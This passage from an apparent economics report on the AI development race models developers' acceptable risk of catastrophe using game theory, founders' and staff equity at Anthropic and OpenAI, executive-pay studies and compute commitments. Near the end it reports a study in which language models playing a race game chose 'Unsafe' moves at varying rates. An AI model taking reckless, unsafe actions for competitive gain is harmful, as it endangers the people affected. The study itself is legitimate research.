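| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| 0.20 | 17% | 50% | 46% |
| 1.00 | 83% | 90% | 88% |

The risk rises with enmity, and usually with the number of teams. It also rises when teams learn one another's capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. Seeing a rival close behind gives a team a particular reason to cut corners that it wouldn't have if it knew nothing. Tan similarly concludes that monitoring lets the leader slow down if it proves a rival is far behind, but could start a rush to deploy if it proves the rival is about to do so.

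Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so their model does not directly cover unequal stakes. But their reasoning about the case where capabilities are public shows whose enmity would matter if the teams differed. Suppose A leads the runner-up by 0.1 in capability. To overtake A, the runner-up must accept a level of safety 0.1 lower than A's. If B is the runner-up, it has too little to gain from winning to do this, and A can take every precaution. If C is the runner-up, overtaking is worthwhile whenever A's level of safety is above 0.5. A must therefore cut its safety to 0.5 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster becomes 50 percent. A's own enmity has no effect on the result. However, some team always builds the AI in this model, so it cannot show when developers would refrain.

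Polborn lets players value the prize differently and finds that they all still choose the same level of restraint. A player more careful than the least restrained one lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it relaxes until it matches the others. Complete recklessness is always a possible outcome, because nobody gains from being careful alone.

Polborn's worked example, in which risk rises in proportion to the loosening of restraint, can be applied to the stakes of A, B and C. Suppose a product 10 percent more powerful than its only rival wins 57 percent of the time. If only A and B compete, B's stakes determine which outcomes can last, and the safest of these has a 3.7 percent risk of catastrophe. Adding C raises the risk to 13.3 percent, whereas adding another developer with B's stakes instead would lower it slightly, to 3.3 percent. C's stakes therefore cause the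 increase, but all three developers would behave identically, so their equal caution would be poor evidence to an outsider that their stakes are equal.

A small technical lead can matter even more than the stakes. If a product that was 10 percent more powerful won 95 percent of the time, the risk would be 28 percent with only A and B competing. Polborn also assumes that loosening restraint costs nothing. If it required heavy investment, players who valued winning much less might fall behind instead of matching those who valued it most.

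Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and catastrophe becomes more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account of the work by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

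Polborn's earlier paper found that the pressure to relax restraint was usually greatest with two competitors, while the newer paper finds that more firms mean more danger. The results probably differ because developers in the earlier model become safer by limiting what their technology can do, while those in the newer one have to spend resources on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but that its effect on the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, they may spend some of the extra resources on safety. Anyone using these models to predict the effect of a new developer therefore needs to know what safety requires as well as what the newcomer stands to gain.

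### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Commentators often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by proceeding whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If they are right, developers will not keep a voluntary agreement to refrain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, wrote in 2024 that any agreement on superintelligence would be very unstable in a close race because it would be so easy to break out.

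*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race is often a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own, and each prefers to hunt the stag only if the other will help. Developers would likewise prefer to refrain if they were sure the others would, and would proceed otherwise. In the post's model, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the risk of catastrophe passes a certain level. That level is 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

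These figures come from G / (G + L), the stand-alone threshold. The post gives both sides the same stakes, so they always play the same game, but sides with unequal stakes may be playing different games. The next table uses the earlier example, in which the risk is 10 percent if one developer proceeds and 12 percent if two do, and assumes that two racing developers are equally likely to win.

| | If nobody else proceeds | If one rival proceeds | Type of game |
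|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refrains | Refrains | Harmony game |
| B | Refrains | Proceeds | Stag hunt |
| C | Proceeds | Proceeds | Prisoner's dilemma |

Game theorists call A's situation a harmony game, because refraining is best for A whatever the others do. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* grants, in an author's reply to a comment, that such games become more common if a losing developer's AI can also cause a catastrophe, because joining then adds risk. B would keep a voluntary agreement if it trusted C, but C would break one, so both race. The expected result is −9.2 for B and −0.8 for C, when both could have had zero. By joining instead of letting C go ahead alone, B gains only 0.3 and lowers C's expected result by 10.8.

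C would therefore benefit from a rule that bound everyone, unless it thought its chance of beating B was above 55 percent. In that case it would rather race than have both refrain, and it would oppose the rule. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita making the related point that companies that call for regulation need not be acting out of public spirit, since common rules can relieve them of pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

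Models of competing states contain the same disagreement. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that two countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, while cooperation becomes more stable when the risk is greater. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, and finds that they end up sabotaging each other. Tan objects that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race starts. He argues that once the race is under way, each side should assume that the other is accelerating. The disagreement is largely about q, and evidence about a particular rival could help to settle it.

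Even in a stag hunt, developers may find it hard to trust each other enough. If the risk stays at 10 percent however many proceed, B refrains as long as it thinks a rival is less than 53 percent likely to go ahead. If B would lose 5 from a rival's success, the limit falls to 36 percent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* correctly points out that the size of this loss does not affect whether the game is a stag hunt. But it does affect how much assurance B needs to hold back, so people who doubt that an agreement would last have reason to worry about the loss.

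The order of moves can make restraint easier. C proceeds in the table because it treats B's decision as fixed. But suppose C moves first, B can see what C does, and B still has time to catch up. C's expected result is then −0.8 if it proceeds, because B follows, and zero if it refrains, because B refrains too. So C does better to refrain, even though its stand-alone threshold is twice the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer pace, because its competitors respond by slowing down too. The prospect of B's response would not restrain C if C could take the step in secret, or if it were so far ahead that B had little chance of catching up.

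## Estimating the gains of founders and staff

So far this report has used invented numbers for the developers' gains. For a real company, the easiest part to estimate is the money its founders and staff would make. Anthropic had to disclose its founders' holdings when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and a lawsuit revealed comparable figures for OpenAI. It is harder to estimate how much risk such a fortune would lead someone to accept, because that depends on how rich the person already is.

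### From shares to a personal gain

A person's gain from a step, like a company's, is the improvement over refraining, not the full value of their holding. Suppose a founder owns 240 million shares at $83 each, or about $20 billion, and success would leave the shares worth a quarter more than refraining would. The founder's gain is then about $5 billion. The share price may not rise by a quarter on the day, because investors may already expect the step to succeed. In that case, most of the gain comes from avoiding the price drop that would follow a decision to refrain.

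An analyst should then subtract what the person will not keep. This includes awards they have not yet earned, the price of exercising options, anything they will give away, and tax, which can take about half of a large stock award in California.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff own

Anthropic's seven founders own nearly equal stakes in the company. Each had between 237 and 241 million shares after the listing, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. Each had sold about 3.4 million shares for some $280 million. Differences in their shareholdings are therefore unlikely to explain any disagreement among the seven about a risky step.

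These values change quickly. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $81.91 on November 24. By December 3 they had reached $121.04, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*, which cites CNBC. Each founder's holding had grown by more than $9 billion in nine days, to about $29 billion. That increase is nearly twice the gain from the step in the example above, so an estimate based on a single day's price could be badly wrong.

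All seven founders have pledged to give 80 percent of their equity to philanthropic causes, which would leave each with about $4 billion at the offering price. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. A founder who keeps the pledge may still care about the value of the pledged shares, because a higher price means more money for the causes they chose.

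Anthropic also encourages staff to give. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, employees who joined before May 17, 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for every one they pledge. An employee who pledges $5 million of stock therefore directs $20 million to charity. The scheme gives staff who care a great deal about those charities more to gain from the company's success.

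News reports put the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* explains that this figure comes from multiplying 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units (promised shares) by $83. It leaves out the cost of exercising the options, but that is only about $5 billion, at an average of $2.91 a share. More importantly, it includes a great deal of equity that employees do not yet own. None of the restricted stock units had vested at the listing. About $73 billion of the $119 billion in paper gains on options had vested at the end of September, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. If the same proportion of options was vested in November, staff unconditionally owned less than 40 percent of the total.

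Individual holdings also vary widely around the average. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each and 2,800 hold more than $10 million. The typical employee therefore has somewhat over $10 million, about a quarter of the average. Sacra, a research firm, counts only vested equity and estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million. Both firms' estimates come from models, since Anthropic does not publish individual holdings. The typical holding is more useful than the average for estimating how staff would react to a risky step.

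### What OpenAI's leaders own

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money in it. Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) gives the company's valuation at the time as $852 billion, so he owned about 3.5 percent. His figure is less certain than those for Anthropic's founders because OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly. Perez's *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* (2026) reports that Brockman later said the company could be ready to list in 2027.

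Brockman was testifying in a suit by Elon Musk, who accused him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Musk's lawyers argued that money had led Brockman to support the change to a for-profit company. The Indian Express reports that Altman gave Brockman a share of his family office in 2017, then worth $10 million. Brockman also admitted owning shares in the chip start-up Cerebras while OpenAI was planning to buy its chips. The court never decided whether these interests had influenced him. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

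Altman owns no equity in OpenAI and earns about $76,000 a year there. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports that he now regrets turning equity down. He may still benefit indirectly from OpenAI's success through Helion, a fusion company in which he has invested hundreds of millions of dollars. He left Helion's board in March 2026 because the two companies were looking to work together.

If equity largely determined how much risk a leader would accept, Altman should be far more cautious than Brockman. They have shown no obvious difference of that size in how they have run OpenAI together. This is only one pair of people, and Altman may have expected to receive equity eventually, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that shareholdings explain much of the top leaders' willingness to take risks.

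### Vesting, options and sales

Staff equity usually vests, meaning that employees earn it by staying at the company, typically over four years. Unvested equity gives an employee a reason to want the company to succeed and a reason to avoid being fired. An employee who objects to a dangerous step may therefore have more to lose by speaking up than by letting it go ahead.

Even vested shares can be hard to sell. Before a company lists, employees mostly depend on tender sales, in which the company or an investor offers to buy some of their shares. In 2025, Anthropic let employees who had worked there for at least two years sell up to 20 percent of their shares, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. After a listing, insiders usually agree not to sell for a period called a lock-up. Anthropic let ordinary employees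 sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and up to 35 percent more after its annual results, but its founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

Selling lowers a person's threshold for later steps. Someone who has sold half their shares gains half as much from the next success, but a fatal catastrophe would be at least as bad for them as before. A sale soon after a risky step can instead raise the threshold for that step, because the seller may sell at the higher price before the harm appears. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes a rule that makes this harder. After the first two opportunities to sell, most Anthropic staff must schedule sales at least 30 days in advance, and many must wait 60.

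Options can reward risk for a different reason. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and its holder can decline to use it, so its value at expiry cannot fall below zero. Suppose a cautious plan would leave a company's shares at $85, while a gamble would be equally likely to leave them at $20 or $140, an average of $80. Ordinary shareholders should prefer the cautious plan. But a recent hire with an option to buy a share at $80 would make $5 from the cautious plan and an average of $30 from the gamble, because the option pays $60 if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails.

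An early hire who can buy at $3 would make $82 from caution and an average of $77 from the gamble, so this employee, like the shareholders, would prefer caution. Most of Anthropic's options have similarly low exercise prices. The average is $2.91, so the shares would have to fall by more than 96 percent from the offering price before the typical option protected its holder from further losses. People who join when the share price is high, and receive options at that price, have much more reason to gamble.

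Shares cannot fall below zero in value. If a catastrophe did more damage than the company could pay for, shareholders would lose only their investment, whether the damage was twice the company's value or 20 times. In an extinction, financial losses wouldn't matter. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone. Investors therefore have little reason to discount its shares for that possibility, so a high share price is no evidence that they consider extinction unlikely.

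### Whether money can justify a risk of death

Charles Jones's method for weighing economic growth against extinction also works for one person, so an analyst can use it to test whether the fortunes of founders and staff could justify a step that might kill them.

The method requires assumptions about the value of life and about risk aversion, which economists use to measure how quickly extra money loses its value. Jones treats a year of life as worth about six times what a person consumes in that year, roughly in line with American estimates of what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. At a risk aversion of 1, the logarithmic case, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, while at 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

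Consider someone with ordinary consumption who cares only about their own consumption and survival. Death costs them 6 for each year they would have lived. If their risk aversion is 1, doubling their consumption adds 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, so the highest risk of death they would accept for it is

0.69 / (0.69 + 6) = 10.4%

If their risk aversion is 2, the first doubling of consumption adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 1. No amount of money can then justify a risk of death above 1 / (1 + 6), or 14.3 percent. Someone who already consumes 100 times as much has already gained 0.99. They would lose 6.99 by dying and gain at most 0.01 from further wealth, so their limit is 0.14 percent.

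| Increase in consumption | Ordinary person, risk aversion 1 | Ordinary person, risk aversion 2 | 100 times richer, risk aversion 1 | 100 times richer, risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10.4% | 7.7% | 6.1% | 0.07% |
| Tenfold | 27.7% | 13.0% | 17.8% | 0.13% |
| Hundredfold | 43.4% | 14.2% | 30.3% | 0.14% |

The choice between a risk aversion of 1 and 2 makes an enormous difference for the rich. The economist Raj Chetty (2006) inferred risk aversion from how people change their hours of work when their pay changes. His central estimate was about 1, and he argued that values above 2 were hard to reconcile with the evidence. But his data came from ordinary workers, and nobody has comparable estimates for billionaires.

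A risk aversion of 2 also implies that, if ordinary consumption is $50,000 a year, someone who spends $5 million a year would pay about $330,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing a year of life. An ordinary person would pay $30. The many rich people who go heli-skiing or fly their own planes do not seem to be that careful. The figure of 0.14 percent is therefore probably too low, though it is unclear by how much.

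### Founders and employees compared

The same method gives rough thresholds for people with holdings like those at Anthropic. Suppose the shares would be worth a quarter more after a successful step than after refraining. Suppose also that an employee holds $5 million in shares and a founder who has honored the pledge holds $4 billion. Both spend 3 percent of their wealth each year, and the employee also spends $150,000 from salary. A successful step would then raise the employee's spending from $300,000 to $337,500 a year, and the founder's from $120 million to $150 million.

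The table gives the highest risk the founder and the employee would each accept, first of death and then of a smaller catastrophe that makes the shares worthless but leaves everyone at the company alive. After the smaller catastrophe, the employee still has a salary and the founder still has $180 million in cash from earlier sales. The figures are illustrative.

| | Death, risk aversion 1 | Death, risk aversion 2 | Worthless shares, risk aversion 1 | Worthless shares, risk aversion 2 |
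|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 1.5% | 0.27% | 14.5% | 10% |
| Founder | 1.6% | 0.001% | 6.7% | 0.9% |

With a risk aversion of 2, the employee would accept more than 200 times as much risk of death as the founder, so equity should matter much more to staff than to billionaires. With a risk aversion of 1 (the logarithmic case), the two accept almost the same risk, because the founder has more to lose by dying but also gains a larger percentage increase in spending. The common claim that billionaires have too much money to be tempted by more therefore depends on the value of extra money falling faster than in the logarithmic case.

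In either case, the money a founder could spend does not come close to justifying a 10 percent risk of death. It could do so only if the founder thought the danger would exist anyway. If a rival is 90 percent likely to take the step, and the founder would gain nothing from the rival's success, the highest risk the founder would accept rises from 1.6 to 14 percent with a risk aversion of 1. With a risk aversion of 2, it rises only to about 0.01 percent. A founder who knowingly accepts a 10 percent risk is probably pursuing something other than personal consumption.

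Founders may gain status and control as well as money. Another billion dollars is worth less to someone who is already rich, but the value of being the person who built the first superhuman AI, or who decides how the world uses it, may not fall as a fortune grows. People can also have control without a large financial stake. Anthropic's founders could give away nearly all of their shares and still jointly control a majority of the shareholder vote, and Altman runs OpenAI without owning any of it. If the founders mainly want control, their charitable pledges do little to lower their thresholds.

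Many employees could rationally accept a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that would ruin the company, but not cause extinction, for a 25 percent increase in the value of their shares. Personal equity therefore explains recklessness about accidents, lawsuits and leaks much better than it explains recklessness about extinction.

### Whether pay makes executives take risks

Most of the evidence on pay and risk comes from ordinary companies. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2006), in *Managerial Incentives and Risk-Taking*, studied large American firms between 1992 and 2002. They measured how much each chief executive's wealth would change if the company's share price became more volatile. This depends mainly on the executive's stock options. The average chief executive stood to gain about $80,000 from a one-percentage-point increase in volatility, compared with about $600,000 from a 1 percent rise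 in the share price. Companies whose chief executives stood to gain more from volatility spent more on research, invested less in buildings and equipment, and borrowed more.

Companies that want to take risks may also choose to pay this way, so the cause is hard to isolate. Coles and colleagues tried to adjust for this statistically. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012) had a better test in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*. An accounting change in 2005 made options look more expensive in company accounts, and firms sharply cut their use of them. If options had been causing much of the risk-taking, it should have fallen too, but Hayes and colleagues found little sign that it did.

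The financial crisis of 2008 is a closer parallel to AI, because a few firms took risks that harmed many outsiders. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) examined nearly a hundred large American banks. Banks that had paid their chief executives more in options did no worse in the crisis than others, but the paper found some evidence that banks did worse when their chief executives' wealth depended more on the share price. The chief executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crash, and lost about $30 million on average. They would presumably have sold some if they had known they were gambling with their own fortunes, so most of them probably misjudged the danger.

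But an executive who loses heavily in a collapse may still have had much to gain from taking risks. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) examined Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives took out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and about $1 billion at Lehman in bonuses and share sales. They lost a great deal in the crash but still came out well ahead. Tender sales similarly let the staff of unlisted AI companies sell shares before any collapse. None of these executives was risking their own life, so the studies are relevant to smaller catastrophes but provide little evidence about extinction.

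### How staff at AI companies have behaved

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, which put at risk a tender sale at a valuation of about $86 billion from which many employees expected to profit. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and he returned within five days of his dismissal.

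Many employees also trusted Altman and thought the board had handled the matter badly, so we can't tell from the letter how much the money mattered. But the episode shows how staff equity can affect a company whose directors have none. OpenAI's outside directors owned no shares, yet the employees had an effective veto over them because there would have been no company to direct without staff. Employees could presumably use the same veto against directors who refused to take a profitable but dangerous step.

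Equity can also discourage people from criticizing a company. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Altman apologized, said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity, and promised to change the documents. Such a threat can distort estimates of risk even if it is never carried out, because the people who know most about a company's safety problems have a financial reason not to describe them.

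Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, left before his equity had vested, according to NDTV. Fear of death does not explain such decisions well. One resignation hardly changes the chance of catastrophe, so it does little to protect the person who resigns, while the loss of equity is certain. People who leave on these terms are probably acting on principle, and a model of private stakes that counted only money and survival would not account for them.

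Staff with equity in AI companies also signed a 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier", although slower progress could well reduce the value of their shares. This is weaker evidence than a resignation, because signing requires little sacrifice and a slowdown that applied to every company would not leave any of them behind. On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The letter suggests that many employees would accept a smaller gain for less danger, but it does not show whether they would do so while competitors carried on.

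Tiền Phong's *Mỹ* reports that Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, told CNN that few people leave Anthropic, because they know what they would be giving up. Many presumably also stay because they believe in the work. If those who care least about the money are the first to leave on principle, the staff who remain to influence the next decision will on average be more willing to proceed, even if nobody's shares have risen in value.

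## Estimating the gains of the company

Founders and staff profit from a risky step only if it makes their company more valuable. Two companies could release equally good models on the same day and gain very different amounts, depending on what they already sell, who is ahead, what bills they have to pay and what other income they have. (The figures in the worked examples are again invented.)

### Replacing a product or defending it

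The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because the new product takes sales from the monopolist's old one. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose an established company earns 100 from its current model and would earn 140 from a better one, a gain of 40. A newcomer would earn only 60 from the better model, but all 60 would be a gain. If each would lose 360 in a catastrophe, the established company's threshold is 10 percent and the newcomer's is about 14 percent.

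Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that the established company may still have the stronger incentive to be first, because it has a monopoly to protect. If the newcomer releases the better model, competition will lower prices and the established company will earn 50 instead of 100. Being first is then worth 90 (140 − 50) to the established company and only 60 to the newcomer.

The balance between these two effects depends on q, here the chance that the other company goes ahead. The rival payoff, R, is −50 for the established company and zero for the newcomer, which gives these thresholds:

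| | q = 0 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | 10% | 22% | 70% |
| Newcomer | 14% | 22% | 63% |

The established company is more cautious than the newcomer when q is below 40 percent and bolder when q is above 40 percent. Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever spends more is sure to get the invention. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that if success is uncertain and the new product would make the old one worthless, the established company invests less than the newcomer, as Arrow's argument suggests.

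AI models lose value so quickly that a new one has little steady income to replace. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier.

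Anthropic would not necessarily lose 80 percent of its revenue if it released nothing for six months. Customers move to the newest Claude model because it is available, and many would stay with an older one until a rival offered something better. The cost of a delay therefore depends mostly on how fast rivals improve and cut their prices. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97 percent since the end of 2024. At that rate prices halve in a little over four months, so a company that released nothing for six months might have to charge about 60 percent less for the same work, although its costs would presumably fall too.

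Customers can also leave easily. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of the largest have no long-term contract, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. For a company in this position, q is high and R is clearly negative, so the wish to pre-empt rivals probably outweighs the replacement effect.

### What caution costs Anthropic

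Anthropic warns investors that its precautions may let less careful rivals improve their models faster, according to Yeni Şafak. As an example, the company says it put off training a new base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

The cost of such a delay can be roughly estimated from Anthropic's revenue, which rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, or about 14 percent a month. If all of that growth came from new models, delaying every new model by a month would reduce revenue by about 12 percent, or $2 billion a quarter. The true cost was probably much smaller, because Anthropic kept releasing other models in the meantime.

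Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence that safety measures are expensive. But the company may have more to lose later. On thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can do much of the work of building better AI. If the company believes this, it would give up far more than a month's growth by refusing to hand that work to its AI.

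As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic could lawfully accept these costs. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must also consider the interests of others the company affects.

### Why a company that is behind may take more risk

A company that is losing ground has less to protect. Suppose a leader will be worth 210 if it takes a step that succeeds and 190 if it refrains. A laggard will be worth 30 if it takes the step and succeeds, but 2 if it refrains, because its customers are leaving. A disaster would bankrupt whichever company caused it but leave its staff alive. The leader has a gain of 20, a loss of 190 and a threshold of 9.5 percent. The laggard has a gain of 28, a loss of 2 and a threshold of 93 percent.

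If the catastrophe were extinction, the people running both companies would also die. Suppose their deaths add 1,000 to each company's loss. The leader's threshold then falls to 1.7 percent and the laggard's to 2.7 percent, so the laggard is still bolder, but by much less. A weak market position, like personal equity, therefore explains recklessness about extinction much less well than recklessness about smaller disasters.

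To gain much, a company that is behind also needs a real chance of catching up. One that would move only from fifth place to fourth might gain almost nothing. In AI, catching up is quite realistic. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI's owner SpaceX but said the lead might not last, since Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI buildout. By the third quarter, according to thezvi, Anthropic was struggling relative to OpenAI, before a new model put it back in front. An analyst therefore has to check who is behind when the decision is made, because the order may change within a few months.

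### Experiments on leading and trailing

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analyzed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played such a race in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 more points than Safe, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

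A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all their earnings. The probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

Fernández Domingos and Han had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. One possible reason is that a few Unsafe choices substantially raised expected earnings in every group. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice would win the whole prize. Even with the maximum at 90 percent, that choice carried only a 10 percent risk and raised a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

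The clearest pattern, found in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who was level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). When the analysis left out first-round choices, the effect was slightly smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). By contrast, the estimates imply that players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again if they were ahead.

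The rules also gave trailing players a reason to be reckless. Someone who expected to lose could take the extra points for Unsafe without any risk, much like a company that is about to fail anyway. A setback hurt only the player who had it, so the experiment provides little evidence about disasters that harm outsiders. Fernández Domingos and Han also note that every group faced the same competition, so they could not compare behavior with and without a rival.

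In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. They collected 60 playing records from each model and compared the first five rounds with those of the human players. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 percent for three Gemini models.

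They also ran races with three to five players, in which the players shared four points each round in proportion to their speed and each Safe choice cost one point. The prize and the risk followed the same rules as before. GPT-5-nano's response to its position depended on how the prompt described the company's executive:

| Description of the executive | Unsafe choices when leading | Unsafe choices when last |
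|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 33% |
| Cautious about gambles | 6% | 12% |
| Moderate | 41% | 33% |
| Willing to gamble | 63% | 50% |

GPT-5-nano took more risks in last place only when the prompt did not describe the player or described it as cautious. With no description, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time in every position. Some figures are based on few decisions, such as 58 for the cautious player in last place, and the researchers did not assign positions at random.

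The models may not have understood the game. In a separate test, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated the expected payoff correctly 17 percent of the time. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness, but only weak evidence that being behind makes players reckless in general.

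### How compute commitments make waiting costly

AI companies sign contracts for chips and data centers years in advance. Signing makes proceeding more attractive relative to refraining, because the company can no longer save that money by refraining. After that, the bill itself should not affect the company's decision, since it must pay either way.

Suppose a training run needs computing power that costs 30. Success would bring in 50, and a catastrophe would cost 450 on top of the computing bill. A company that is still free not to rent the computing power has a gain of 20, a loss of 480 and a threshold of 4 percent. Once it has signed a contract that it can't cancel, its gain is 50, its loss is 450 and its threshold is 10 percent. If it could instead use the contracted computing power for something else worth 20, the threshold would be 6 percent.

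As of a November 10 amendment to its filing, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $71 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $452 billion by the end of 2030. A version of the filing from a week earlier gave a total of $895.4 billion. That total excluded another $150 to $175 billion that Anthropic might pay under agreements with no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

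Other published totals are lower because they count different things:

- **$518 billion** comes from an earlier, confidential prospectus and covers six partners over about a decade. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic must pay about 80 percent of it regardless of use. Most of the rest is a deal with xAI that Anthropic could largely cancel at 90 days' notice.
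- **$542 to $567 billion** consists of $417 billion in agreements with computing providers and $125 to $150 billion in capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026).
- **$807 billion** is an estimate by MarketWatch that mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes.

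The spending that Anthropic cannot cancel matters more than its total spending for estimating the cost of waiting. For example, its contract with Amazon requires it to spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 and pay the difference if it uses less, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Amazon has also offered up to $15 billion in financing, which it will release only as Anthropic reaches certain levels of computing capacity.

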